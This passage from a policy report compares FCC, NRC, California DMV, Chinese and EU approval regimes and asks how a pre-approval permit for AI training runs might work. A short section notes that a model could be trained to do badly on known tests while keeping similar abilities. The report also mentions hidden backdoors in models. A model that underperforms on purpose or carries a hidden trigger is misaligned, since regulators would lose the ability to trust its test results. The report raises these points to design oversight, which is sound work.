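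SpaceX also needs FCC licences to operate its satellites, and these have their own deadlines. A licence brings no subsidy, but it gives the holder rights to radio frequencies that other companies may want, so the FCC tries to stop companies from holding licences for networks they never build.

Under sections 25.164 and 25.165 of the FCC's rules, as they stood in 2025, the operator of a constellation like Starlink had to launch half its satellites within six years of receiving its licence and the rest within nine. It also had to post a surety bond, under which an insurer pays the government if the operator gives up the licence or misses the first deadline. The amount at stake rose with each day the operator held the licence:

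amount = $1 million + $4 million × (days since the licence ÷ 2,192)

An operator that gave up after three years would owe about $3 million, rising to $5 million after six years. An operator that missed a deadline could also lose its right to launch the remaining satellites. In October 2025 the FCC proposed replacing all of its satellite licensing rules.

The bond grows the longer a company keeps others from using the frequencies, whereas a letter of credit grows with the public money the company has received. But $5 million is small compared with the billions a large constellation costs, so the threat of a smaller licence probably matters more to a serious operator. The bond is better at deterring speculators, who might otherwise apply cheaply for a licence and hope to sell it.

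### The cost of checking late

The FCC let in many bidders because it wanted competition, and relied on the long application to remove those that could not perform. This protected the fund, since nearly all the defaults happened before any money had left it, but it did not protect the areas that companies had won in the auction. Once LTD won an area, its rivals there lost, and the Benton Institute points out that the FCC had no reserve bidders to call on when a winner defaulted. The areas that LTD and Starlink still held in August 2022 had waited twenty months and received no subsidy.

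BEAD has since taken on many of the abandoned places, but it excludes locations where the carrier defaulted after 6 June 2025. South Central Connect, an Arkansas company owned by an electric cooperative, gave up 13 of its 48 block groups at the end of 2025 because construction costs had risen. Neither programme will now fund connections for some of the homes there. The FCC can fine companies that withdraw, and it refused to waive more than $25 million in penalties for Mercury Broadband. But a fine does not connect the homes, and it does little to deter a company that could not afford to pay it.

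The FCC could have done some of the later checks earlier with little extra work. It could have seen without an engineer's diagram that a company with 15,000 customers might struggle to serve half a million locations. Limiting each bidder's winnings according to its size and finances would have caught this before the auction, and the detailed plans could still have waited until afterwards. A reserve bidder for each area would have shortened the wait, but it might have wanted a higher price and would have had to keep its offer open for months.

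Strict checks after the award can also drive out carriers that have already built. Easton Utilities, a small Maryland provider, left the fund in May 2026 after connecting 400 locations. Broadband Breakfast's *Easton Utilities Withdraws from RDOF over Testing Costs* (2026) reports that the provider calculated the required speed tests would cost more than its whole $180,000 award. It could have tested the roughly 44% of customers who used its managed Wi-Fi without extra cost, but the rules required a random sample of all its customers.

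## Permits to build, licences to operate and equipment certification

A company that wants to open a radio or television station in the United States must get a construction permit from the FCC before it builds, and then a licence for regular broadcasting. The second check comes when there is a finished station to inspect. The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund also checked companies in two steps, but both came before the first payment.

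### From construction permit to licence

Section 319 of the Communications Act, titled *Construction permits* in the U.S. Code, requires a community group that wants to build an FM station to tell the FCC about its citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. The group must also give the station's location, frequency, power, type of transmitter, hours of operation and expected completion date. Before anyone puts up a mast, engineers can use these details to estimate how far the signal will carry and whether it will interfere with other stations.

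The permit gives the earliest and latest dates on which the station may begin operating. If the station is not ready in time, the group automatically forfeits the permit, unless the FCC grants an extension or the delay was outside the group's control. As with satellite licences, the deadline stops a company from holding a frequency it never uses.

Once the group has built the station, it can test the equipment. Most stations can then start test broadcasts of programmes after notifying the FCC, as long as they apply within ten days for the licence, which broadcasters call a "licence to cover" the permit. A station may therefore be on air for some time before it has a licence. The FCC can suspend these test broadcasts without a hearing, and allowing them does not commit it to granting the licence.

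At the second step, the FCC has little discretion. Under section 319(c), it "shall issue" the licence if the station meets all the terms of the application and permit, and nothing that has happened or come to light since the FCC granted the permit would make operating the station contrary to the public interest. The FCC could refuse the group a licence if it discovered that the application had concealed the station's real owner, but not because new commissioners thought their predecessors had chosen the wrong applicant, since nothing about the station would have changed.

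The procedure is also narrower, because the U.S. Code exempts these licences from the ordinary application process in section 309, which lets rivals and listeners petition the FCC to deny an application. Under section 1.68 of the FCC's rules, the agency grants the licence without a hearing if it can make both findings, and otherwise must hold a hearing on specified issues.

Section 316, the U.S. Code's *Modification by Commission of station licenses or construction permits; burden of proof*, still lets the FCC modify a permit or licence, but the FCC must notify the holder and give it a chance to protest. These limits protect the money the holder spends between getting the permit and getting the licence. South Dakota had asked Western Wireless to build a network before finding out whether it qualified for subsidy. A broadcaster also builds before it has final approval, but it knows on what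 grounds the regulator can still refuse.

### Two ways to license a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has used both an open second step and a narrow one. Before 1989 every reactor needed a construction permit and then an operating licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit*. Part 50 of the NRC's rules still allows this route.

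A Part 50 construction permit settles much less than a broadcaster's permit does. The applicant describes the main features of the design but can leave some technical detail until later, and can propose research to resolve open safety questions during construction. The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that and the NRC agrees. The NRC judges the finished design when the applicant applies to operate the plant. This process suits a new type of reactor, but the applicant may have spent billions of dollars before learning that the NRC objects to something fundamental.

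Part 52, which the NRC introduced in 1989, moves most of that judgement to the beginning. A company can apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses for the company to carry out, each with an acceptance criterion. A criterion might require a cooling pump to deliver at least a stated flow of water. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant meets every criterion. Opponents who want a hearing at that stage have to show that the plant fails a particular criterion and that the failure matters for safety, so they cannot reargue the whole design.

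Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to complete this process. The NRC issued the reactor's combined licence to Southern Nuclear in February 2012. Power Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation* reports that the licence contained 398 sets of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, and that the company finished them on 29 July 2022. On 3 August the NRC (2022) authorised the company to load fuel and begin operation. The reactor entered commercial service in July 2023.

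The NRC needed only five days at the end because it had done most of the checking during construction. In its formal notice, the NRC (2022) based the finding mainly on its own inspections and its review of notifications the company sent as the work progressed. A regulator that checks against a list in this way needs inspectors on site for years, even though the final decision is quick.

The list also made changes harder. A company had to wait for an exemption from the NRC before it could depart from Tier 1, the specially protected part of the design information in a Part 52 licence. Applicants had put more into Tier 1 than they needed to, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In a rule it proposed on 1 July 2026, the NRC acknowledged that some of the Tier 1 changes requested at Vogtle may not have been important to safety.

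### What changed in nuclear licensing in 2026

The 2026 proposal would let companies make certain Tier 1 changes without an exemption. It would also tie the detail required in a construction permit application more closely to the findings the NRC must make. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that a company could start building parts of a plant that do not affect safety once the NRC had accepted its application for review. Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

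On 25 March 2026, the NRC approved a third route, Part 53. It is a voluntary alternative to Parts 50 and 52 in which applicants propose their own measures of risk and show how the design satisfies them (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). The two-step route has also revived. TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, received the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. A company with an unfamiliar design may prefer to start building before it can write hundreds of acceptance criteria.

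### How the FCC certifies equipment

The FCC approves Wi-Fi routers by model instead of licensing each one, and a manufacturer can then sell as many identical copies of an approved model as it likes. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that almost every product that emits radio-frequency energy, even unintentionally, needs authorisation.

To get a router certified, the manufacturer sends a sample to an accredited laboratory, which measures its emissions. A telecommunication certification body, usually a private company that the FCC recognises, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Makers of some products less likely to cause interference can have them tested and then declare compliance themselves.

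Before approval, the manufacturer can build prototypes, test them and take orders that are conditional on approval, but it generally cannot deliver the product to consumers. After approval, whether it must file again depends on how a change affects the radio signal. It can replace a part without filing anything if the emissions don't get worse. If they do but remain within the limits, it must submit new test results and wait for acceptance. If it raises the maximum power or redesigns the circuit that sets the frequency, it needs a new certificate. Some radios can change their power or frequency through software alone, so the FCC has a separate procedure for those updates.

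Certification bodies also retest samples of the products they have approved, and the FCC can demand a unit from the manufacturer. The FCC has worked with online shops to remove millions of listings for prohibited devices. It has also acted against laboratories that foreign adversary governments own or control, because certificates depend on reliable laboratory testing. In November 2026 Legal 500 reported that the agency had barred two products from sale because they contained chips from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei.

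This system works well for interference, because a laboratory can measure a router's signal in a few days and the next router off the production line will behave almost identically. Security is harder to certify, because an attacker may find a flaw that no test looked for, or the manufacturer may introduce one in an update.

### Conditional approval for foreign drones and routers

Since December 2025 the FCC has refused to authorise new models of certain foreign-made products. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and nothing on the list can receive a new authorisation. The list used to name particular companies, such as Huawei, but the FCC added almost all foreign-made drones and their critical components on 22 December 2025, and foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026. In July it added power inverters and advanced robots, according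 to Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List*.

Both the drone and router listings provide for "conditional approval", which exempts a product or class of products from the list. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security grants the approval, and the FCC then has to update its list. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC adds drones to the covered list*, the FCC has no discretion in the matter. An exempt router still needs the usual radio tests and certificate.

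The notice on routers from the FCC (2026) includes guidance on what an applicant must show:

- who owns and runs the company, including every owner of 5% or more, and any foreign government influence;
- where every component comes from, who controls the software updates, and why the company does not already make the router in the United States;
- a dated plan to start or expand American manufacturing, with the planned investment and quarterly progress reports.

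A company officer must certify that the information is complete and accurate. The approval lasts up to 18 months, and a company that knowingly breaks its terms loses the approval and cannot apply again. For example, the router maker Netgear's approval runs from 14 April 2026 to 1 October 2027, as the FCC (2026) recorded in July.

The list does not include security test results. The departments may examine the devices more closely than the guidance suggests, since they can request more information and the applications are not public. But as written, the rules let an applicant qualify mainly by showing who controls it and promising to move production. These requirements are closer to the promises and plans with dates of a subsidised telephone carrier than to product certification. They may reduce the risk that a foreign government interferes with a factory, but routers made in American factories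 can also be insecure.

The government did write technical criteria for toy drones, which it exempted altogether. To qualify, a toy must meet a dozen requirements, including a take-off weight below 150 grams, a flight time under ten minutes, and no camera or satellite navigation. Anyone with a sample can check whether it meets them, so the maker does not need an individual assessment.

By November 2026, 71 companies had received conditional approvals, and the average review had fallen from 40 days to 24, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The FCC said the companies had promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs. These figures measure industrial policy and review speed, not the security of the approved products.

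The approvals also depend increasingly on continued compliance. Drone approvals were originally due to expire at the end of 2026, but since July they have lasted as long as the company keeps to its manufacturing plan and its products pass updated vetting.

Companies can keep selling models that the FCC authorised before the listings, but they generally cannot change them in ways that need a new authorisation. Applied literally, this rule would have left millions of devices without security fixes, so the FCC issued waivers for software updates. The waivers for drones last until at least January 2029. Requiring a product to stay the same as the version that passed its tests can make it less safe if it needs repairs.

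### Operating before full approval

Some equipment needs to operate before anyone can say whether it works. A company with a new kind of transmitter can apply to the FCC for an experimental licence, which allows tests for a limited period at specified frequencies and locations. The company must not cause harmful interference to licensed users, must tolerate any interference from them, and must stop transmitting if the FCC tells it to. In some cases it can include members of the public in a trial.

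Special temporary authority is a shorter permission for an immediate need. A broadcaster whose mast has blown down might use it to transmit from another site while rebuilding. Under section 309(f) of the Communications Act, the FCC can also allow temporary operation while an application is pending, for up to 180 days at a time, if extraordinary circumstances mean that delay would seriously harm the public interest. Extensions are possible, so temporary operation can last a long time.

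Experimental operation produces evidence for the full application. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies support commercial applications with data from reactors in Department of Energy and Department of War demonstration programmes. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must identify every difference between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. For example, a small reactor on a remote military base may provide good evidence about its fuel but much less about the risks of operating near a city.

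An experimental licence is safe only if the regulator can confine the harm and end the test. A transmitter, for example, stops interfering when somebody switches it off. Such a licence would not suit a trial in which participants could take away a copy of an AI model's weights.

### What each tool needs

The FCC can issue a broadcast construction permit only if it knows in advance what a good station would look like. It can write the terms because power, frequency and location largely determine how much interference a station causes. A combined licence for a reactor requires more foresight, since someone has to write hundreds of criteria that, if met, together show the plant is safe. Licensing under Part 50 requires less foresight because the NRC can postpone the hardest questions to the operating licence, but the company bears the risk that the NRC will then decide against it.

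Equipment certification depends on a reliable test, manufactured units that match the tested sample, and a rule for deciding which changes to the product require recertification. A regulator can grant an experimental licence without settled criteria or a finished product, but only because it limits who and what the experiment can affect.

These differences suggest that, as a rough rule, a regulator can make binding promises before construction if it can predict from the design how a product will behave. Otherwise, it must either leave open the decision on whether to license operation or find measurements of the finished product that everyone accepts in advance.

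### A construction permit for a training run

During a training run, a developer's computers adjust a model's weights to improve its answers, often over weeks or months. The advance authorisation that *Certified Safe* proposes for large runs might include requirements like those in Section 319.

| A broadcast permit specifies | A training permit might specify | Can the developer say this beforehand? |
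|---|---|---|
| Owner, finances and technical ability | The developer, its safety staff and the owner of the computers | Yes |
| Location and type of transmitter | Data centres, and the number and type of chips | Yes, with some changes of site |
| Frequency and power | Amount of computation, size of the model and sources of data | Mostly, though developers adjust a run as it proceeds |
| Purpose and hours of operation | Intended uses, including internal use | Partly, because customers find new uses |
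| Completion date | Dates for the end of training and for testing | Roughly |
| Enough detail to predict interference | Enough detail to predict dangerous abilities | Poorly |

The last row shows the main difficulty. Developers can often forecast that a model trained with more computation will be better on average, but a regulator cannot tell from that forecast whether a particular model will be able to break into a bank's network. A permit could therefore control the inputs to a training run quite precisely and still leave the model's capabilities largely unknown.

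If Congress copied section 319 word for word, the regulator would have to license any model the developer had trained as described, unless something new came to light. An unexpected ability to write cyberattacks would certainly count. But if regulators learn most of what matters about a model only after training, this exception would apply to a large share of applications. The developer would then have little more assurance of a licence than a company with a Part 50 permit.

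Uncertainty about approval affects whether a training run is worth funding. Suppose a developer expects to spend $1 billion on a run and to earn $3 billion if it can release the model, and nothing if it cannot. The run is expected to make a profit only if the chance of approval is more than one in three. The developer might still recover something from a refused model by using it internally, if that were safe, or by adding safeguards and applying again, so comparing the model to an unused reactor overstates the loss.

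A combined licence would give the developer more certainty before it spent the money, because the permit could state the tests that the finished model must pass. One test might require the model to fail at a specified set of attacks on simulated company networks, even with its safeguards removed. Such a list covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, however, and advance knowledge of the tests creates a problem that nuclear inspectors do not have. A bad pump is no more likely to pass a flow test if its maker knows the required rate, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the specified attacks while it remained able to carry out similar ones. The permit might therefore fix the subjects and pass marks while the tasks stay secret.

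A regulator would also need to control what happens during the run. A reactor under construction cannot cause a nuclear accident because it contains no fuel, but a partly trained model may already be capable. Developers routinely save intermediate copies, which staff could run or a thief could steal. The permit would have to specify how the developer must protect these copies, who may use them, and whether the copies may have access to the internet or the training code. It could also require tests at set points, such as each time the computation doubled beyond that of the last approved model. A run using sixteen times as much would then have four tests, including one at the end. The permit would also need to specify which results required the developer to pause and inform the regulator.

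It would also have to define completion. A radio station is complete when it transmits as its permit describes, but a developer can keep training a model after the main run, often to teach it to follow instructions or use other software. The developer could submit one fixed version for the final tests, with a digital fingerprint calculated from its weights. The regulator could later use the fingerprint to check that the developer had released the same weights. But the fingerprint would not reveal changes to the instructions or software around the model, which can also affect its capabilities.

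## AI systems that already need clearance before public use

Some AI products already need clearance before the public can use them. China examines chatbots, California issues permits for driverless cars, and European Union law will require an assessment of AI used in fields such as recruitment. None of these regimes requires a permit to train a model, so a developer can build one first and deal with the regulator when it wants to offer it to customers.

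### China's filing system for chatbots

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to companies that let the public in mainland China generate text, images, audio or video, but not to models that companies keep for internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator.

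In China, a company that files an AI model must in practice wait for approval before opening it to the public, unlike a European broadband company, which only has to give notice before it opens. Baidu had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after receiving clearance. An app that uses a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with local officials.

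The company applies through the regulator's provincial office. It submits a report on its own security assessment, with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials review the papers and can question the chatbot themselves before the national office decides.

A national standard for the assessment, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which all offer such services, helped to draft it. Officials and outside evaluators can also use its methods. An earlier technical document, available in translation as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative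 Artificial Intelligence Services*, also relied on companies to carry out their own assessments.

The main tests put questions to the model and count the acceptable answers.

| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of them |
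| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A model fails if it refuses more than 15 out of 300 of these questions.

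### What the Chinese tests measure

Eight of the 31 risks concern political and public-order content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine cover discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, defamation, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

None of the 31 is the ability to carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. An answer that explained how to do either might well count as illegal content. But the test only records the model's answers to the questions, so a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it passes. The test does not establish what the model could do for a user who got past its refusals, whereas the American review of frontier models covers cyber capability itself. The standard's instruction that companies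 inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger, comes closer to addressing this kind of risk.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a company needs to include only 50 on terrorism, or 2.5% of the total. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every one of them and still pass, as long as its failures on other topics came to less than 7.5% of all the questions. Officials who noticed could presumably object, since the topic is politically sensitive.

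The company also writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, then testing it again. If the final assessment reuses those questions, a high pass rate is partly due to the model having been trained on them.

The standard also covers training data. A company must sample each source before collecting data from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collection. Assessors sample at least 10% of the records of these checks, which gives them some evidence about how the company built the model as well as how the model answers.

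### Conditions and results in China

After launch, the company must monitor what users type, employ enough staff to watch the quality of the answers, and accept complaints. It needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and should update them every week and its test questions every month. After an important change to the model, it must repeat its own safety assessment. If the service breaks the Interim Measures, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections or, in serious cases, suspend it.

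The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Its lists show that companies can get approval, but they leave out those that failed or gave up. They also don't include how long each company waited, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for the security assessment, so there is no official measure of delay.

Evidence about compliance and safety is just as limited. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. No official study compares the harm done by chatbots before and after filing began. Chinese chatbots tend to avoid forbidden political content, which suggests that the filing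 system achieves one of its aims, but companies already had strong legal reasons to censor what they published.

Some experts in China want AI systems checked for other dangers before release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by people from Beijing institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

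### California's three permits for driverless cars

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed manufacturers to test self-driving cars with a driver at the wheel since September 2014. In April 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for public use, and by then 50 manufacturers held permits to test with a driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The current rules date from 28 April 2026.

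Before taking a self-driving car onto public roads in California, a manufacturer must test it in controlled conditions that resemble the places where it will drive. The manufacturer must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or its own resources. Under the state DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a testing permit lasts two years and does not allow the manufacturer to charge passengers.

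The manufacturer must then obtain the permits in sequence. A car must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver and another 50,000 without one before the manufacturer can apply to offer a driverless service. A heavy truck needs 500,000 miles at each stage. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total for trucks at a million miles, of which 200,000 must be in California.

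The deployment application costs $3,275. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must include:

- the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle can operate, and what it will do if it finds itself outside them;
- reports of miles driven, collisions, hard braking and, for a driverless car, occasions in the past year when it got stuck in traffic;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the stated use;
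- a plan for working with police and firefighters.

The safety case covers hardware and software failures, situations that a fully working system might misjudge, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. It must explain, for example, what a remote assistant can see through the car's cameras and how much the connection delays the video. The manufacturer signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The manufacturer does most of the testing, but DMV staff review the safety case and can consult outside experts.

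Staff have 30 business days to tell the manufacturer whether the application is complete. Once it is, they have another 30 to point out deficiencies. They also cannot approve a driverless application until 30 days after a public notice. If the manufacturer has not obtained approval within a year of applying, the application expires. These deadlines do not show how long an approval normally takes, since a manufacturer may spend much of the year answering questions.

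The DMV must approve a complete application if it is satisfied, based on testing, that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington points out that the rules do not define the term. The department therefore has a good deal of discretion even after the manufacturer has met every numerical requirement.

### How much 100,000 miles can prove

The required mileage is enough to reveal frequent faults, such as braking hard for shadows or stopping at green lights, but not to show much about deaths. If a car drives 100,000 miles without an injury, we can be 95% confident only that it injures someone less than once in about 33,000 miles. The rule of thumb, when no events have occurred, is to divide the distance by three. American drivers have roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so by the same rule a driverless car would need about 240 million miles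 without a death to show that it was no worse.

No manufacturer could drive that far before launch, so California also asks for a safety case and keeps collecting data afterwards. Under the new rules, manufacturers report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as well as collisions and miles driven. The department needs the mileage to calculate a crash rate, because ten crashes in a month would be worrying for a fleet of 20 cars but might be unremarkable for a fleet of 2,000.

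The best evidence on safety comes from companies that have driven many miles since approval. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, reported far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. Most of the researchers worked for the company, though they used published crash data. The figures cover only one company and include Arizona, which requires much less of manufacturers before launch, so they don't show that California's permits made the cars safer.

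### What needs a new approval

A deployment permit does not expire, but the manufacturer must apply again to enter a new area, use a different type of road, raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour, change its operating hours, remove a restriction (on driving in heavy rain, for example), add a vehicle model or change the level of automation. For a car, reapplying requires another 25,000 miles of testing and an updated safety case.

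A new version of the driving software is not on the list. The manufacturer must identify the software version of each test vehicle, but after deployment it can update the software without new approval if the permitted operating conditions stay the same. It must also promise to make updates that improve safety. This avoids the problem the FCC created when it first barred changes to approved drones and routers. But the DMV is then approving a driving service whose most important component may change many times, and it relies on reporting to find out if an update makes the cars worse.

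### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its first deployment permit in 2021. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxis may charge fares, allowed it to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

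On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The department later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play it all over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials what happened after the stop.

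On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with drivers. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software. It had not resumed driverless service when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

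The suspension worked quickly because Cruise owned the cars and could order all of them off the road. Passengers could take a taxi or a bus instead. The DMV had a much harder time finding out what had gone wrong. Even for a single crash on a public street, it depended on the company for the video and on another agency to discover that something was missing. A regulator of AI models would often have to investigate something documented only in the developer's records.

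The accident was also an example of a risk that testing can miss. A car might drive hundreds of thousands of miles before another vehicle threw a person under it. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but here it was dangerous only because the software misidentified the type of crash.

California's present rules still allow the DMV to suspend a permit at once for misrepresenting safety information or creating an imminent hazard. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the suspension continues in the meantime. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new powers to limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. In August 2023 the department asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The department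 can now impose that restriction, so it can respond to a worrying pattern of faults without closing the service.

### European conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest product rules to two groups of "high-risk" AI systems, defined by how they are used. The first group is systems used for sensitive decisions, such as sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness, marking exams or helping the police. The second is AI that is part of a product already subject to safety law, such as software that controls a medical device.

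Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The company that makes a recruitment tool, for instance, would have to document how it chose its data, how accurate the tool is for different groups of applicants, what it records and how a recruiter can overrule it. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and enters it in an EU database.

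The provider of the recruitment tool assesses it without needing an outside body's approval, much as the makers of some radio equipment in the United States test a product and declare that it complies. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by a third party, known as a notified body. When AI is part of a product, whether a notified body is needed depends on the existing safety law for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law lets it rely on official technical standards.

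Most of the regime is therefore not approval regulation in the strict sense. Providers can also conclude that an AI system for one of the listed sensitive uses poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. They must document their reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment, but a wrongly classified system may be on the market for some time before they do.

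Providers must monitor a high-risk system after sale and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. National authorities can order the provider to correct the system, restrict its sale or recall it, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw the system's certificate. The Act sets no time limit for assessments, because in most cases the provider controls the timetable.

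### Why Europe postponed its assessments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for sensitive uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, lists recruitment, education and border control among the sensitive uses, and medical devices and lifts among the regulated products.

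Legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for accrediting assessors were all late. Without the standards, a company would have had to work out what counted as adequate accuracy or human oversight, and the EU found that compliance was more burdensome than expected. To increase the supply of assessors, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already check certain products assess the AI in them for 18 months, under certain conditions.

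Systems on sale before the new dates can stay on the market, and companies can sell more copies of them without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before those dates, and perhaps to delay improvements afterwards.

Nobody has had to complete one of these assessments under the Act, so experience so far is limited to preparation, and there is no evidence yet about how long the assessments delay products or whether they prevent harm. The EU wrote its obligations first and left the detailed tests for later, whereas California could tell manufacturers how many miles to drive and China could tell chatbot companies how many questions to ask.

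### General-purpose models in the EU

A company does not need approval to release a general-purpose model in the EU. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required it to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An American or Chinese company that puts its model on the European market has the same duties as a French one, because the Act applies wherever the developer is based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

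Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for a reply from the Commission before releasing the model. It can follow a code of practice to show how it meets these duties, although following the code does not create a legal presumption that it has complied.

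The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong when customers use the model through the developer's servers, but weak once its weights are public.

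### The Commission's assessments before market entry

The Omnibus does make the Commission responsible for assessing some systems before they reach the market. These are systems that need a third-party assessment and that the Commission's AI Office supervises. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the model and the system.

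Suppose a developer builds a face recognition system for sports stadiums on its own general-purpose model, and the system requires outside assessment. The Commission would be responsible for checking the system before the developer could sell it, but not for deciding whether the developer could release the underlying model. A chatbot built on the same model would not need the assessment merely because the face recognition system did.

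The task is probably small for now, because biometric systems are the only sensitive use that can require third-party assessment, and national authorities keep responsibility in some fields that already have a specialist supervisor. It could still matter as a precedent, because the staff who supervise general-purpose models would gain some experience of deciding whether a product may go on sale. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with the necessary expertise. The office would need them if the law later extended this role to the models themselves.

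### Why approval is easier when the use is fixed

A robotaxi runs on known streets, and everyone agrees that hitting a pedestrian is a failure. California can therefore ask for test miles driven in the places and conditions where the service will run. If the company wants to operate elsewhere, it has to seek approval again. The maker of a recruitment tool can likewise test it on applications from the kinds of people who will apply, though employers, applicants and regulators may disagree about what counts as a fair result.

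The uses of a general-purpose chatbot are not mapped out in this way. The same model may help one user with a school essay, another with a contract and a third with the software of a power station. EU law assesses the high-risk uses and leaves the model free to enter the market, subject to later intervention. This approach can catch a biased recruitment tool, but it is much less suited to a danger that comes from the model itself and does not depend on any product the developer meant to sell, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's computers.

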